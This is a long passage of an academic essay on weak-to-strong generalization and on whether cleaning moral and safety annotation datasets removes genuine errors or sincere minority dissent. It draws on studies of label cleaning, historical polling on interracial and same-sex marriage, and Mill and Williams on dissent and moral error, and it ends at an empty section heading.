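The most direct research on whether a learner can correct its teacher began with Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the people. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels the student had closed:

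$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

In one test on photographs, the teacher classified 56.6% correctly and the student 64.2%. The same strong model trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so the student recovered about 42% of the gap between the teacher and that model. On language tasks, students trained in the ordinary way often recovered between 20% and 50% of the gap, but they usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot response people preferred.

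Burns and colleagues improved the results on language tasks by adding a confidence term to the training loss. If $f$ is the student's prediction, $f_w$ the weak teacher's label and $\hat f$ the student's own prediction rounded to a definite yes or no, the new loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, the standard training loss. For the largest students, the weight $\alpha$ rises from zero to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. Suppose the teacher gives "wrong" a probability of 90% but the student leans towards "acceptable". At full weight, the student's target for "wrong" is $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.225$, so training strengthens the student's disagreement with the teacher. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the term raised the typical recovered share of the gap from about 25% to nearly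 80%.

The confidence term does not measure whether the student or the teacher is right. It helps when the student already has a better grasp of the task than its teacher, as a large language model usually does. If the teacher were a dissenter who labels a practice "acceptable" and the student had learned the common view that it is wrong, the same term would push the student back towards the common view.

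Four of the 22 language tasks came from ETHICS. They covered justice, duties, virtues and utilitarian judgments, and in one a model had to decide whether an excuse was valid. Burns and colleagues treated the ETHICS labels as correct, so the teacher's errors were places where a small model had failed to learn those labels, and a student that outperformed its teacher was better at predicting them. If the labels contained a shared moral error, a student that avoided it would have scored lower. The tasks are therefore evidence that a strong model can infer ordinary moral opinion from a weaker model's inaccurate labels, but they provide very little evidence about errors in that opinion.

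A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant, although it used science questions. Burns and colleagues gave students labels with different kinds of mistakes:

- When the mistakes were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- When the mistakes came from a simpler model that the student could imitate perfectly, the student hardly improved on its teacher.
- When they added random mistakes to the simpler model's labels, the student recovered roughly the simpler model's accuracy. It had removed the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones.

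In another test, they wrote the teacher's answer into every question, which made it trivial to copy. Ordinary training then recovered almost none of the gap, and even the confidence term recovered only about 5%.

Human moral errors are probably easy for a language model to imitate. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their weak teacher's mistakes, but warned that this may not carry over to human teachers, because language models learn from human writing and will be good at predicting what people say. That writing may also have included many of the test tasks, so some of the students' improvement may come from recalling what people had already written. The photograph test suggests that recall does not explain all of the improvement, since the student in that test had not been trained on any labels before its teacher's.

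Later theory has clarified which errors a student can remove. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations by whether they assume that the student can represent more than its teacher, that training constrains the student differently, or that training stops before the student learns the teacher's errors. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) find that in a simple image network, a student with plenty of data corrects labels early in training but can get worse if training continues too long.

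*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives conditions under which a student model's error shrinks as the square of its teacher's, so that cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student is more likely to beat its teacher if it approximates the teacher's posterior mean, which is roughly the average over the different teachers that training could have produced. Averaging removes whatever varies between teachers but keeps mistakes they all make. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a compatible result for linear regression, where a student filters out much of the random variation in its teacher's labels, but a structural deficiency in the teacher limits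 what the student can learn.

To test whether a model can correct a shared moral error, researchers would need labels from people who all held the mistaken view and an independent standard for scoring the model. They could train the model on a past society's moral verdicts and score it against a judgment that later generations reached. But if the model had already been trained on later generations' books, it could pass without correcting anything.

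## What happened when moral and safety datasets were cleaned

Researchers have cleaned several real datasets about morality and safety, and they usually report that a model trained on the cleaned data did better. These gains are hard to interpret because in some studies the cleaning also changed the test, and in others the judge of the results had much the same preferences as the program that did the cleaning.

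### Removing disagreement from moral tags

The most direct case is *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, in which Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) cleaned three collections of texts that annotators had tagged for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The Twitter corpus has about 35,000 tweets on seven topics, such as Black Lives Matter and the 2016 US presidential election. Its annotators chose from eleven tags: a virtue and a vice for each of the five values, plus "non-moral". The news corpus has 63,958 passages that 557 annotators highlighted in articles, and the Reddit corpus has 16,123 comments.

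Their first filter removes whole texts on which annotators disagreed. If $c_j$ annotators gave text $t$ the tag $j$, the text's entropy is

$$H(t) = -\sum_j P_j \log P_j, \qquad P_j = \frac{c_j}{\sum_k c_k}$$

Entropy is zero when everyone chooses the same tag, and it rises as the choices spread out. One tweet reported that the police had beaten Freddie Gray and that he was unarmed. Gray was a Black man who died in 2015 after a spinal injury in Baltimore police custody. Annotators gave two votes each to "harm", "cheating", "betrayal" and "non-moral", and one each to "authority" and "subversion". With natural logarithms, the tweet's entropy is 1.75, out of a maximum of 2.40 for eleven tags.

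Mokhberian and colleagues illustrate high entropy with three tweets, each with a different cause. The tweet about the beating raises several moral concerns at once. Another reads "no justice, no peace", and annotators tagged it "degradation" and "non-moral", which the researchers consider unrelated to the text. In the third, the writer celebrates the arrest of six officers over Gray's death and asks, "who r the thugs now?!" The researchers say its tags depend on whether the annotator supports what the police did. They therefore recognised that high entropy can come from a mistake or from a difference in outlook. But the filter uses only the tag counts, so it deletes all three tweets with all their tags.

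This filter removes evenly divided texts first because they have higher entropy. If five annotators split four to one between two tags, the entropy is 0.50, and if they split three to two, it is 0.67. Confident learning instead kept the evenly divided group D and removed the smallest minorities. Lone dissenters still do not benefit from the filter, because Mokhberian and colleagues trained their classifier to predict only the most common tag for each text, with ties broken at random.

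The second filter removes single judgments and can leave the rest of a text's tags in place. A language model first turns every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For a judgment that gives text $t$ the tag $j$, let $a$ be the average distance from $t$ to the other texts with that tag. Let $b$ be the average distance from $t$ to the texts with some other tag, for whichever other tag is nearest. The judgment's silhouette coefficient is

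$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If a tweet lies at an average distance of 1.2 from the texts tagged "subversion" and 0.9 from those tagged "fairness", the judgment "subversion" has a silhouette of $(0.9-1.2)/1.2 = -0.25$. Cleaning removes the judgments with the lowest values first, on the reasoning that departures from the collective judgment indicate errors. That is plausible when someone has tagged the wrong tweet. But the judgments of a few annotators who see celebrating the officers' arrest as an attack on authority will also have low silhouettes if most people tag such tweets "fairness".

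For each filter, Mokhberian and colleagues compared the classifier with one trained after deleting the same share of the data at random.

| Corpus | Removing high-entropy texts | Removing low-silhouette judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Improved | Improved |
| News | No improvement | Improved |
| Reddit | Slightly improved | Improved |

The annotation method explains the news result. Each annotator looked for one assigned value in an article, so many passages have a single tag and an entropy of zero, even if that tag is wrong. When two annotators with different assigned values highlighted the same sentence, their tags look like a disagreement, although neither annotator rejected the other's tag.

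### An easier test

Mokhberian and colleagues filtered each corpus before splitting it into training and test portions, so the filters also removed difficult texts and unusual judgments from the test portion. As in the four-group example, this can raise a classifier's score even if the classifier has learned nothing more. Deleting texts at random does not control for this, because it leaves the test as hard as before.

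Some of the improvement may still be real, but the published comparison cannot show how much. The classifier also became more confident in the remaining labels, which Mokhberian and colleagues take as a sign that fewer of them were mistaken. But confidence would also rise if the filter had removed sincere dissent.

In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) applied three error detectors to data on 870,514 phone apps, labeled by whether each app had disappeared from the store. They removed flagged apps from the training data but left the test data unchanged. No detector improved the model's predictions, and the more apps they removed, the worse the model did. This is one dataset, and it has nothing to do with morality. An uncleaned test can also mislead, since its mistaken labels count against a model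 that gets those cases right. Northcutt and colleagues found that cleaning did help on a reliable test in their image experiments, where they had inserted the errors themselves.

Mokhberian and colleagues warn that filters like theirs could remove the labels of particular demographic groups. They suggest deleting a weighted share of labels from each group, or prioritizing keeping labels from minorities. They do not report how many labels their own filters removed from each group, so the study does not show whether this happened.

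### Correcting labels in safety data

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) carried out the largest cleaning effort on safety data, described in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*. They built a tool called Docta and ran it on 11 datasets for training or testing harmless language models. Seven of these use the same roughly two million online comments, labelled for qualities such as toxicity, insult and threat. The other four, which include Anthropic's harmlessness data, contain conversations with chatbots.

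Docta judges a label by the labels on similar texts. It assumes that a text and its nearest neighbours have the same true label, and that the error rates do not depend on what the text is about. It then counts how often an example and its two nearest neighbours carry each combination of labels. If $u$ is the chance that a truly unsafe text is labelled "unsafe" and $v$ is the chance that a truly safe one is, then

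$$P(\text{all three labelled unsafe}) = P(\text{unsafe})\,u^3 + P(\text{safe})\,v^3$$

Similar equations hold for the other combinations, and Docta estimates the error rates that fit them best. In effect, it uses three similar texts with one label each instead of one text with three labels. Like other methods that compare neighbours, it misses errors shared across a whole topic.

To choose which labels to correct, Docta gives each one a score. If a share $\hat y_j$ of the neighbours carry the label $j$, the score is

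$$\text{score}(j) = \frac{\hat y_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k \hat y_k^2}}$$

If an example has eight "safe" neighbours and two "unsafe" ones, a "safe" label on it scores 0.97 and an "unsafe" label scores 0.24. If the estimated error rates imply that 500 of the "unsafe" labels are wrong, Docta changes the 500 with the lowest scores.

On average, the method flagged 6.16% of the labels, ranging from 2.22% for obscenity in the comments to 15.11% in Anthropic's harmlessness data. Zhu and colleagues call these label errors but note that people did not fully verify them. They also count differences in standards as a source of error, such as when one annotator calls a post harmful only if it contains offensive words and another objects to milder trolling. If the dataset has no written policy on which standard to use, both annotators may be applying their own correctly.

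Anthropic's annotators compared two conversations and picked the more harmful. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled one conversation "harmful" and the other "harmless", although both might be harmful. They attribute the poor quality of these labels mainly to this split. We can therefore learn little about the annotators from the 15.11% figure. When Zhu and colleagues kept the pairs together, Docta flagged 5.4%.

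They also asked in-house reviewers to check 1,000 of the flagged toxicity labels. The reviewers agreed with Docta's correction in 415 cases and with the original label in the other 585. Their verdict depended heavily on the direction of the change:

| Docta's correction | Labels checked | Reviewers agreed with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic to toxic | 903 | 342 (38%) |
| Toxic to non-toxic | 97 | 73 (75%) |

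A comment counted as toxic in this dataset if at least about 30% of its annotators had called it toxic, so a "non-toxic" label means that roughly 70% or more did not. When Docta changed "non-toxic" to "toxic" because similar comments had a different label, it mostly overruled a majority of the people who had read the comment, as in the firefighter example. The labels already left out the judgments of outvoted annotators, because the dataset's builders had combined the votes on each comment into one label.

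The reviewers also disagreed with 189 of 1,000 labels that Docta had not flagged. Zhu and colleagues report that Docta caught 68.71% of the errors the reviewers found. But Docta had flagged half of the reviewed comments, compared with under 5% of the whole dataset, so at the sample's rates it would catch only about a tenth of such errors in the full dataset. Since the reviewers rejected almost a fifth of the unflagged labels, people probably disagree about where toxicity begins, and a good part of the "error" may reflect that disagreement.

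Docta did better in a smaller check. In samples of 200 texts from each of three datasets, cleaning raised the share of correct labels from 89–92% to 95–97%. However, the person who decided which labels were correct had read ChatGPT's explanations first, so their judgments were not independent of ChatGPT.

### Mistakes and judgment calls

Zhu and colleagues published examples of labels they corrected, but only some of those labels were plain mistakes. They chose the examples to illustrate mislabelling, so these are probably clearer cases than the typical flagged label.

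| Text | Docta's correction | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Asked how to hack Amazon for free books, a chatbot answers that this cannot be done legally | Unsafe to safe | Plain mistake |
| A chatbot supplies a list of insults for French people | Safe to unsafe | Plain mistake under most policies |
| A chatbot asks a user what they need help with | Harmful to harmless | Probably a side effect of splitting conversations |
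| A commenter says doctors order tests because they are paid to | Toxic to non-toxic | Contestable |
| A chatbot describes tools for picking locks | Safe to unsafe | Contestable |
| A chatbot advises a married user on having an affair discreetly | Safe to unsafe | Contestable |
| A chatbot repeats claims linking vaccines to autism, then says there is no proven evidence | Unsafe to safe | The original label looks better |

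The chatbot's question about what the user needed came from Anthropic's collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. Zhu and colleagues cut those conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole conversation. An innocent opening exchange could therefore be labeled "harmful" because of something the chatbot said later.

Cleaning could discard dissent in the contestable cases. An annotator may label the advice on adultery "safe" through carelessness, or because they think a safety filter shouldn't judge what consenting adults do. Docta was also inconsistent about such cases. It changed an explanation of how to siphon petrol from "unsafe" to "safe" and the description of lock-picking tools from "safe" to "unsafe", although both kinds of knowledge have honest and dishonest uses.

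Models trained on the corrected labels usually scored higher, but part of the gain again came from changes to the test labels. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to say which of two Anthropic conversations was more harmful. It was right 63.74% of the time when trained and tested on the original labels, and 70.32% when trained and tested on cleaned labels. But the model trained on the original labels scored 70.16% on the test items whose labels cleaning had left unchanged, so dropping the other items was enough to produce almost the whole increase. On the same unchanged items, the model trained on cleaned labels scored 72.21%, about two points higher.

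The best evidence in Docta's favour is a test on 2,000 comments for which the in-house reviewers had settled the disputed labels. Two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, detected toxic comments better after training on cleaned data. BERT's score rose from 0.47 to 0.54 and GPT-2's from 0.41 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Cleaning therefore brought the models closer to these reviewers' judgments, even though the reviewers rejected most of the individual corrections in their sample. This doesn't show that the original labels were mistakes, since the reviewers may have had a stricter standard than the original annotators.

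### Deleting and flipping preferences

Preference data are harder to check, because there is often no fact about which response is better. Yeh and Li compared their 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from the language model GPT-4. After each cleaning, they trained a language model on the remaining comparisons and had a separate reward model score its responses.

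The most successful method used a committee of six publicly available reward models. Each model counted as a vote against a label if it gave a higher score to the response the annotator had rejected. Yeh and Li tested both deleting and flipping labels, first when a majority of the models disagreed with the label and then only when all six did. The table shows the average reward, where higher is better.

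| Treatment | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Majority vote, delete | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Unanimous vote, delete | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |

Deleting by majority vote gave the highest reward on all four datasets. It usually helped with other language models and training procedures too, though with one procedure the reward on HelpSteer2 fell from 6.920 to 4.305.

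Flipping the flagged labels in PKU-SafeRLHF instead of deleting them cut the reward by half. If the labels had simply been backwards, flipping them should have worked at least as well as deleting them. Yeh and Li looked at 50 flagged comparisons from HelpSteer2 and found that the prompt was often the problem. Some users had only greeted the chatbot or asked for product descriptions without giving any product details, and the responses were generic or made up. In other cases, the flagged label was correct.

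On PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting only the labels that all six models rejected halved the reward, while deleting every label that a majority rejected raised it by a third. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the committee's votes measure how likely a label is to be wrong, because the unanimously rejected labels should then be the clearest errors.

Cleaning can also raise the reward without using the labels. One of the 13 methods ignores which response the annotator preferred and keeps only the 6,000 or so prompts with the most complex content, measured by the number of topic tags a program assigns to them. On the Anthropic data, which started with 160,800 comparisons, it raised the reward from 6.001 to 6.720. The rise after deleting by majority vote may therefore come from better prompts as well as better labels.

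### Judges with the majority's taste

Even a large, reliable rise in reward would not show that the deleted labels were errors. Suppose a user asks for advice on having an affair, and 70 out of 100 people prefer a reply that gives advice, while 30 prefer a refusal. A reward model trained on many such choices will score the advice higher. A cleaning program that uses this model deletes the 30 labels, and a language model trained on the remaining labels gives advice more often. Its score from another reward model trained on similar choices therefore rises. The rise would be the same whether the 30 people had thought hard about their answers or had all misclicked.

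Yeh and Li scored the results with a reward model that was not on the cleaning committee. They repeated the scoring with two more reward models, which mostly gave the same ranking, although one of them comes from the same developer as a member of the committee. Using separate models guards against the quirks of any one model, but it does not help when all the models have learned to predict what most people prefer.

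The overlap was greater when a language model did the cleaning. OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which labels to remove and, with the same instructions, judged the finished models against one trained on uncleaned data. Even so, on the Anthropic data, the model trained after GPT-4o's deletions won or tied in only 49% of comparisons. A score above 50% would not have meant much, because the measure counts ties as successes. A model that wins 15% of the time, ties 40% and loses 45% scores 55% despite losing three times as often as it wins.

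The main limitation is that Yeh and Li had no known right answer for each comparison, so they cannot say how many of the deleted labels were sound. They acknowledge this, and also that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models can tell comparisons that divide people from those on which people agree. Skywork, one of the reward models in Yeh and Li's committee, scored 0.494 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. When such a model votes against a label, we can't tell from the vote whether nearly everyone would reject the label or four people in ten would support it.

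Language models acting as judges had the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that one judge picked a winner in 73.1% of comparisons where annotators agreed and in 73.8% of those where they were divided. Whether to comply with a request or refuse it is partly a moral question, and when annotators were split between the two responses, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. If a developer used this judge to clean preference data, it would be most likely to discard the labels of people who favour refusing.

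The instructions given to a language model judge can determine how many labelling errors it finds. *Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025) had three copies of the model Gemini vote on whether products in an online shop were in the right category. With neutral instructions, the copies found none of the errors, because they tended to accept whatever label they saw. They began to find errors when the researchers told them to be sceptical of the labels. A researcher can adjust such instructions until the output matches the known product categories, but nobody has correct answers to check moral verdicts against, so the number of moral "errors" may depend on how suspicious the developer tells the judge to be.

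You and Paul's main result, a score of 0.99 out of 1, is circular in a more basic way, because their procedure takes the true category as an input. It measures how far the recorded category is from the true one in the shop's catalogue, and an override lets the program flag an error when that distance is above zero. Without this information, the three copies scored 0.59.

### How much of the disagreement is error

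Estimates of how common real mistakes are would help settle whether cleaning mostly removes mistakes. Xu, Santosh and Plank report that pure error explains under a quarter of disagreements, citing Zhang and colleagues, whose own finding is less precise.

Zhang and colleagues studied MultiPref, in which four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators judged each of 12,000 pairs. They had to obtain the individual judgments specially. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, much as the agreement filter did in ETHICS. Excluding pairs where every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

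The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. Some of the figures are:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

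The researchers conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotators' mistakes. The remaining disagreements are not necessarily annotators' mistakes. The category "errors" covers mistakes in the chatbots' responses, such as invented facts, rather than misclicks by annotators, and some annotators may miss these mistakes or take them more seriously than others. The causes also overlap, adding up to about 160% in each dataset, so an annotator may also have made a mistake on a pair whose responses differ in length. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, which do not show whether a particular annotator was paying attention.

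The study is still good evidence against treating all disagreement as noise, because the pairs usually contain something that reasonable people could disagree about. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly lists annotators' errors as one source of disagreement alongside their preferences and backgrounds, ambiguous texts and badly designed tasks. But most of the variety in these two datasets is about style, such as a preference for a short answer about necklaces, and isn't moral dissent. The share of real dissent could be larger or smaller in data about right and wrong. The refusals in MultiPref are the closest these figures come to such data.

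None of the studies reported here measured the share of flagged moral labels that annotators would reaffirm on a second look, which would bear most directly on the argument. Zhu and colleagues' reviewers judged other people's labels, and Yeh and Li read their flagged comparisons themselves. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did return labels to the people who gave them, but the labels were not about morality. For some datasets it is too late to ask. A toxicity label in the comments data, for example, summarises the votes of several people, so no single annotator could reaffirm or retract it.

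## Minority moral views that later prevailed, and what a learner loses without them

Deleting flagged moral labels, even sincere ones, does no harm if the dissenters are never right (premise 3) or if a model learns just as well without their labels (premise 4). Polls and historical records bear on premise 3 because they show how few people once held some views that almost everyone holds now.

### Views that were once rare

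In September 1958 the polling company Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between Black and White people. 4% approved and 94% disapproved, according to Carroll (2007), in *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages*. Approval reached 20% in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court made such marriages legal nationwide, and passed 50% in 1997. The most recent approval figure is 94%, from Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). Gallup changed the question's wording over the years, but that can't explain a rise of 90 points.

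Support for same-sex marriage rose faster. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) used the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. In 1988, 11.6% agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry, and in 2016, 59.2% did. Both figures count people who neither agreed nor disagreed as not in favour. Gallup (2026), which worded its question differently, found 27% support in 1996, 71% in 2022 and 2023, and 65% in May 2026.

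In April 1688, four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery. The National Park Service's *Germantown Friends' First Protest Against Slavery, 1688* describes it as the first of its kind in Britain's North American colonies. No one polled the colonists to find out how many agreed. The Quakers' monthly meeting found the matter too weighty and sent it to the quarterly meeting, which sent it to the Yearly Meeting for the same reason. *1688 Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery* reproduces the Yearly Meeting's reply, which declined to give "a Positive Judgment in the Case" because it affected so many other places. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, 177 years after the protest.

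Around 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that sex between men should not be a crime. England punished it with death at the time. Bentham examined claims that it caused harm, such as a fall in the population, and rejected them. He never published the essay, which first appeared in print in 1978.

Suppose members of the public had labelled these practices at the time, and a program had then cleaned the labels using the 18% cut-off from the four-group example.

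| View | Share who held it | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Interracial marriage is acceptable, 1958 | 4% | Deleted |
| Interracial marriage is acceptable, 1968 | 20% | Kept |
| Same-sex couples should have the right to marry, 1988 | 11.6% | Deleted |
| Same-sex marriages should be valid, 1996 | 27% | Kept |
| Slavery is wrong, Pennsylvania, 1688 | Unknown, but four people signed | Probably deleted |
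| Sex between men should be legal, England, about 1785 | Unknown | Probably no labels to delete |
| Interracial marriage is wrong, 2021 | 6% at most | Deleted |
| Same-sex marriages should not be valid, 2026 | 32% | Kept |

By 1968, approval of interracial marriage would have survived label cleaning, almost thirty years before most Americans approved. Majority voting would have hidden this view for longer. If 20% of annotators had approved in 1968 and five had voted on each item, approval would have won about 6% of the time.

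The choice of annotators also matters. In 1968, 17% of White adults approved and 75% disapproved, so approval among those with an opinion was about 18.5%, almost exactly at the cut-off. Among Black adults, 56% approved and 33% disapproved. In a dataset labelled only by Black annotators, approval would have been the majority view, and a program might have been more likely to flag the objectors. The Germantown figure also leaves people out. It counts the four Quakers who signed the protest but not the enslaved people of Pennsylvania, who presumably objected to slavery too but were not asked by any meeting.

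Opponents of interracial marriage are now about as rare as its supporters were in 1958. A program that filters labels only by how common they are would delete both groups' labels.

### Acceptance and vindication

The rise in approval in these polls shows only that people changed their minds, not that the minority was right. If approval made a view right, the fall in support for same-sex marriage since 2023 would have made it less right. Fortune (2026), carrying an Associated Press report, attributes most of the recent fall to Republicans, 37% of whom now support same-sex marriage. The latest poll has a margin of error of four percentage points, so the drop in any single year could be chance, but support has now fallen three years in a row.

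Rosenfeld reports that Americans became steadily more hostile to gay and lesbian people between 1973 and 1991, which was the wrong direction by today's majority standards. In 1991, 77% called sex between two adults of the same sex "always wrong", and two years later 66% did. Anyone who took the direction of opinion up to 1991 as a guide to moral truth would have sided with the hostile majority.

Premise 3 therefore has to be supported by moral reasons, and the polls can only show how many people accepted those reasons at the time. The reasons are easy to give in the cases of slavery and interracial marriage. Slavery does terrible harm to people who have not consented to it, while both partners in an interracial marriage have consented. Most anti-realist accounts of moral error would also count the 1958 majority as mistaken, since it is hard to believe that most of them would have kept their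 view after full information and careful reflection. Premise 3 is only the claim that some dissent is right, so one such case establishes it for everyone except error theorists and people who think the majority decides what is right.

In Gallup's 2026 poll, 38% of Americans called changing one's gender morally acceptable, down from 46% in 2021. Both sides of that dispute can hope that later generations will agree with them. The figures don't show which side is right, so they are not much help to someone cleaning a dataset today.

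### How rare such reversals are

Interracial marriage and same-sex marriage come up in this debate because opinion on them changed so much. Views that changed little are more common. Rosenfeld examined all 483 attitudes that the General Social Survey had measured at least three times over at least ten years. The median attitude moved by 5.4 percentage points from the first measurement to the last. Opinion on same-sex marriage moved by 47.5 points, the most of any. In a second survey, which covered a longer period, the average change across 187 attitudes was about 12 points.

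Abortion is closer to the typical case. In 1972, 48.9% of Americans thought a poor woman who could not afford more children should have access to legal abortion, and in 2016, 43.9% did.

These figures make it unlikely that a randomly chosen minority view will prevail, but we can't tell from them how unlikely. Many of the 483 questions, such as those on confidence in Congress, were not about morality, and on many of them opinion was fairly evenly divided at the start. Rosenfeld compared only the first and last measurements, so an attitude that rose and fell back would count as stable. Pollsters also tend not to ask about a practice until someone makes an issue of it. No one was polling on same-sex marriage in 1785, and surveys today omit equally obscure views, whether wise or foolish, for the same reason.

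Many views held by small minorities are also wrong. Some people still sincerely think interracial marriage is immoral, and a few would defend slavery. Suppose 4% of annotators dissent on each of 50 practices, and the dissenters are right about one of them. Deleting all the dissenting labels removes 49 groups of mistaken labels and one group of correct ones. This improves the dataset by any ordinary measure, but whether it is worthwhile depends on which practice the dissenters were right about, since being wrong about slavery is much worse than being wrong about most other things.

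### Mill on hearing the other side

The classic defence of dissent comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society has reason to hear an opinion that nearly everyone rejects, whether it is true or false. People who refuse to hear a true opinion lose the chance to correct a mistake. Arguing against a false one reminds them why their own view is true, and without such argument they come to hold that view as "a dead dogma". Mill thought the most common case was that the accepted view and the rejected one each contain part of the truth.

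Mill considered the objection that people have to act on their opinions even though they might be wrong. Governments have fought unjust wars and levied bad taxes, but nobody concludes that they should never fight or tax. Mill replied that there is a great difference between presuming an opinion true because it has survived every attempt to refute it and assuming it true in order to prevent a refutation.

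This reply applies rather well to label cleaning. A model's confidence in the majority's answer is informative as long as dissenting labels can lower it. Cleaning removes those labels because the model is confident, and the retrained model is even more confident. In the four-group example, a second round of cleaning flagged nothing.

Mill's argument fits label cleaning poorly in other ways. He was writing about silencing people, and an annotator whose label is deleted can still publish, campaign and vote. He also wanted people to hear the dissenters' arguments, and a label contains none. Someone who believes that interracial marriage is wrong learns from the label "acceptable" that another person disagrees, but not why. Mill could consistently accept the deletion of a thousand labels and still insist on keeping the Germantown protest, because the protest gives reasons.

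Mill expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved, and he thought this healthy so long as the opinions were true. But he had little faith in majorities. He wrote that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging. That claim weakens the case for relying on Condorcet's theorem, but it also gives little support to the outvoted annotator, who may still be one of the ninety-nine.

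Mill also denied that truth always defeats persecution. He thought truth's only real advantage is that people tend to rediscover it, sometimes after centuries. A deleted moral view may likewise return when someone collects new labels. The harm from deleting it then depends partly on how long the old dataset stays in use. A dataset cleaned in 1958 and still in use in 1970 would have shown no approval of interracial marriage, even though at least a fifth of the country approved by then.

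### Williams on wrongs that nobody has noticed

Today's dissenters matter more if our own society still has serious moral mistakes to correct, and *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) argues that it probably does. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which responsibility is spread widely through society, as with slavery or the Holocaust. He gives two arguments that we are in the middle of one without knowing it.

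One argument is an induction from history. Nearly every other society has done terrible things that many of its members sincerely thought right. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right. Williams adds that the first such generation would most likely have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

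The other argument is arithmetical. Suppose we are 95% confident that each of 15 practices, such as the treatment of prisoners or of the world's poor, is not catastrophically wrong. If the 15 judgments are independent, the probability that we are right about all of them is

$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$$

At least one is then more likely than not to be a catastrophe. The result depends on how the possible mistakes are related. If all 15 judgments rest on the same moral theory and are either all right or all wrong, the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 5%. If the possible catastrophes exclude one another, the chance is $15 \times 0.05 = 75\%$. Williams thinks the true figure is higher than the calculation assuming independence implies, because a full list would be longer than 15, some items would have a probability above 5%, and many do exclude one another, since we cannot, for example,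 be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

Both arguments assume moral realism, as Williams acknowledges. The induction also relies on present-day moral views to judge that past societies did wrong, so a reader who comes to doubt those views should be somewhat less sure of those judgments.

We can't tell from these arguments which practice is the catastrophe, or whether any current minority has found it. It could be something nobody has thought of. Williams gives the far-fetched example that each human brain may contain a second, subordinate consciousness that no one has ever tried to help. Annotators would not have labelled such a wrong, so there would be no dissent to preserve. Where people do disagree, there are often minorities on both sides of the majority, and they can't all be right. For example, some people may think a country fights too many foreign wars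 while others think it fights too few.

Williams wants a marketplace of ideas in which good ideas beat bad ones and spread. He does not ask society to value all dissent, and he complains that too many people still believe childhood vaccines are linked to autism. Applied to datasets, his argument supports making moral mistakes easier to discover. Keeping sincere minority labels may help, but so might deleting accidental labeling errors that make the sincere labels harder to see.

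### What changed people's minds

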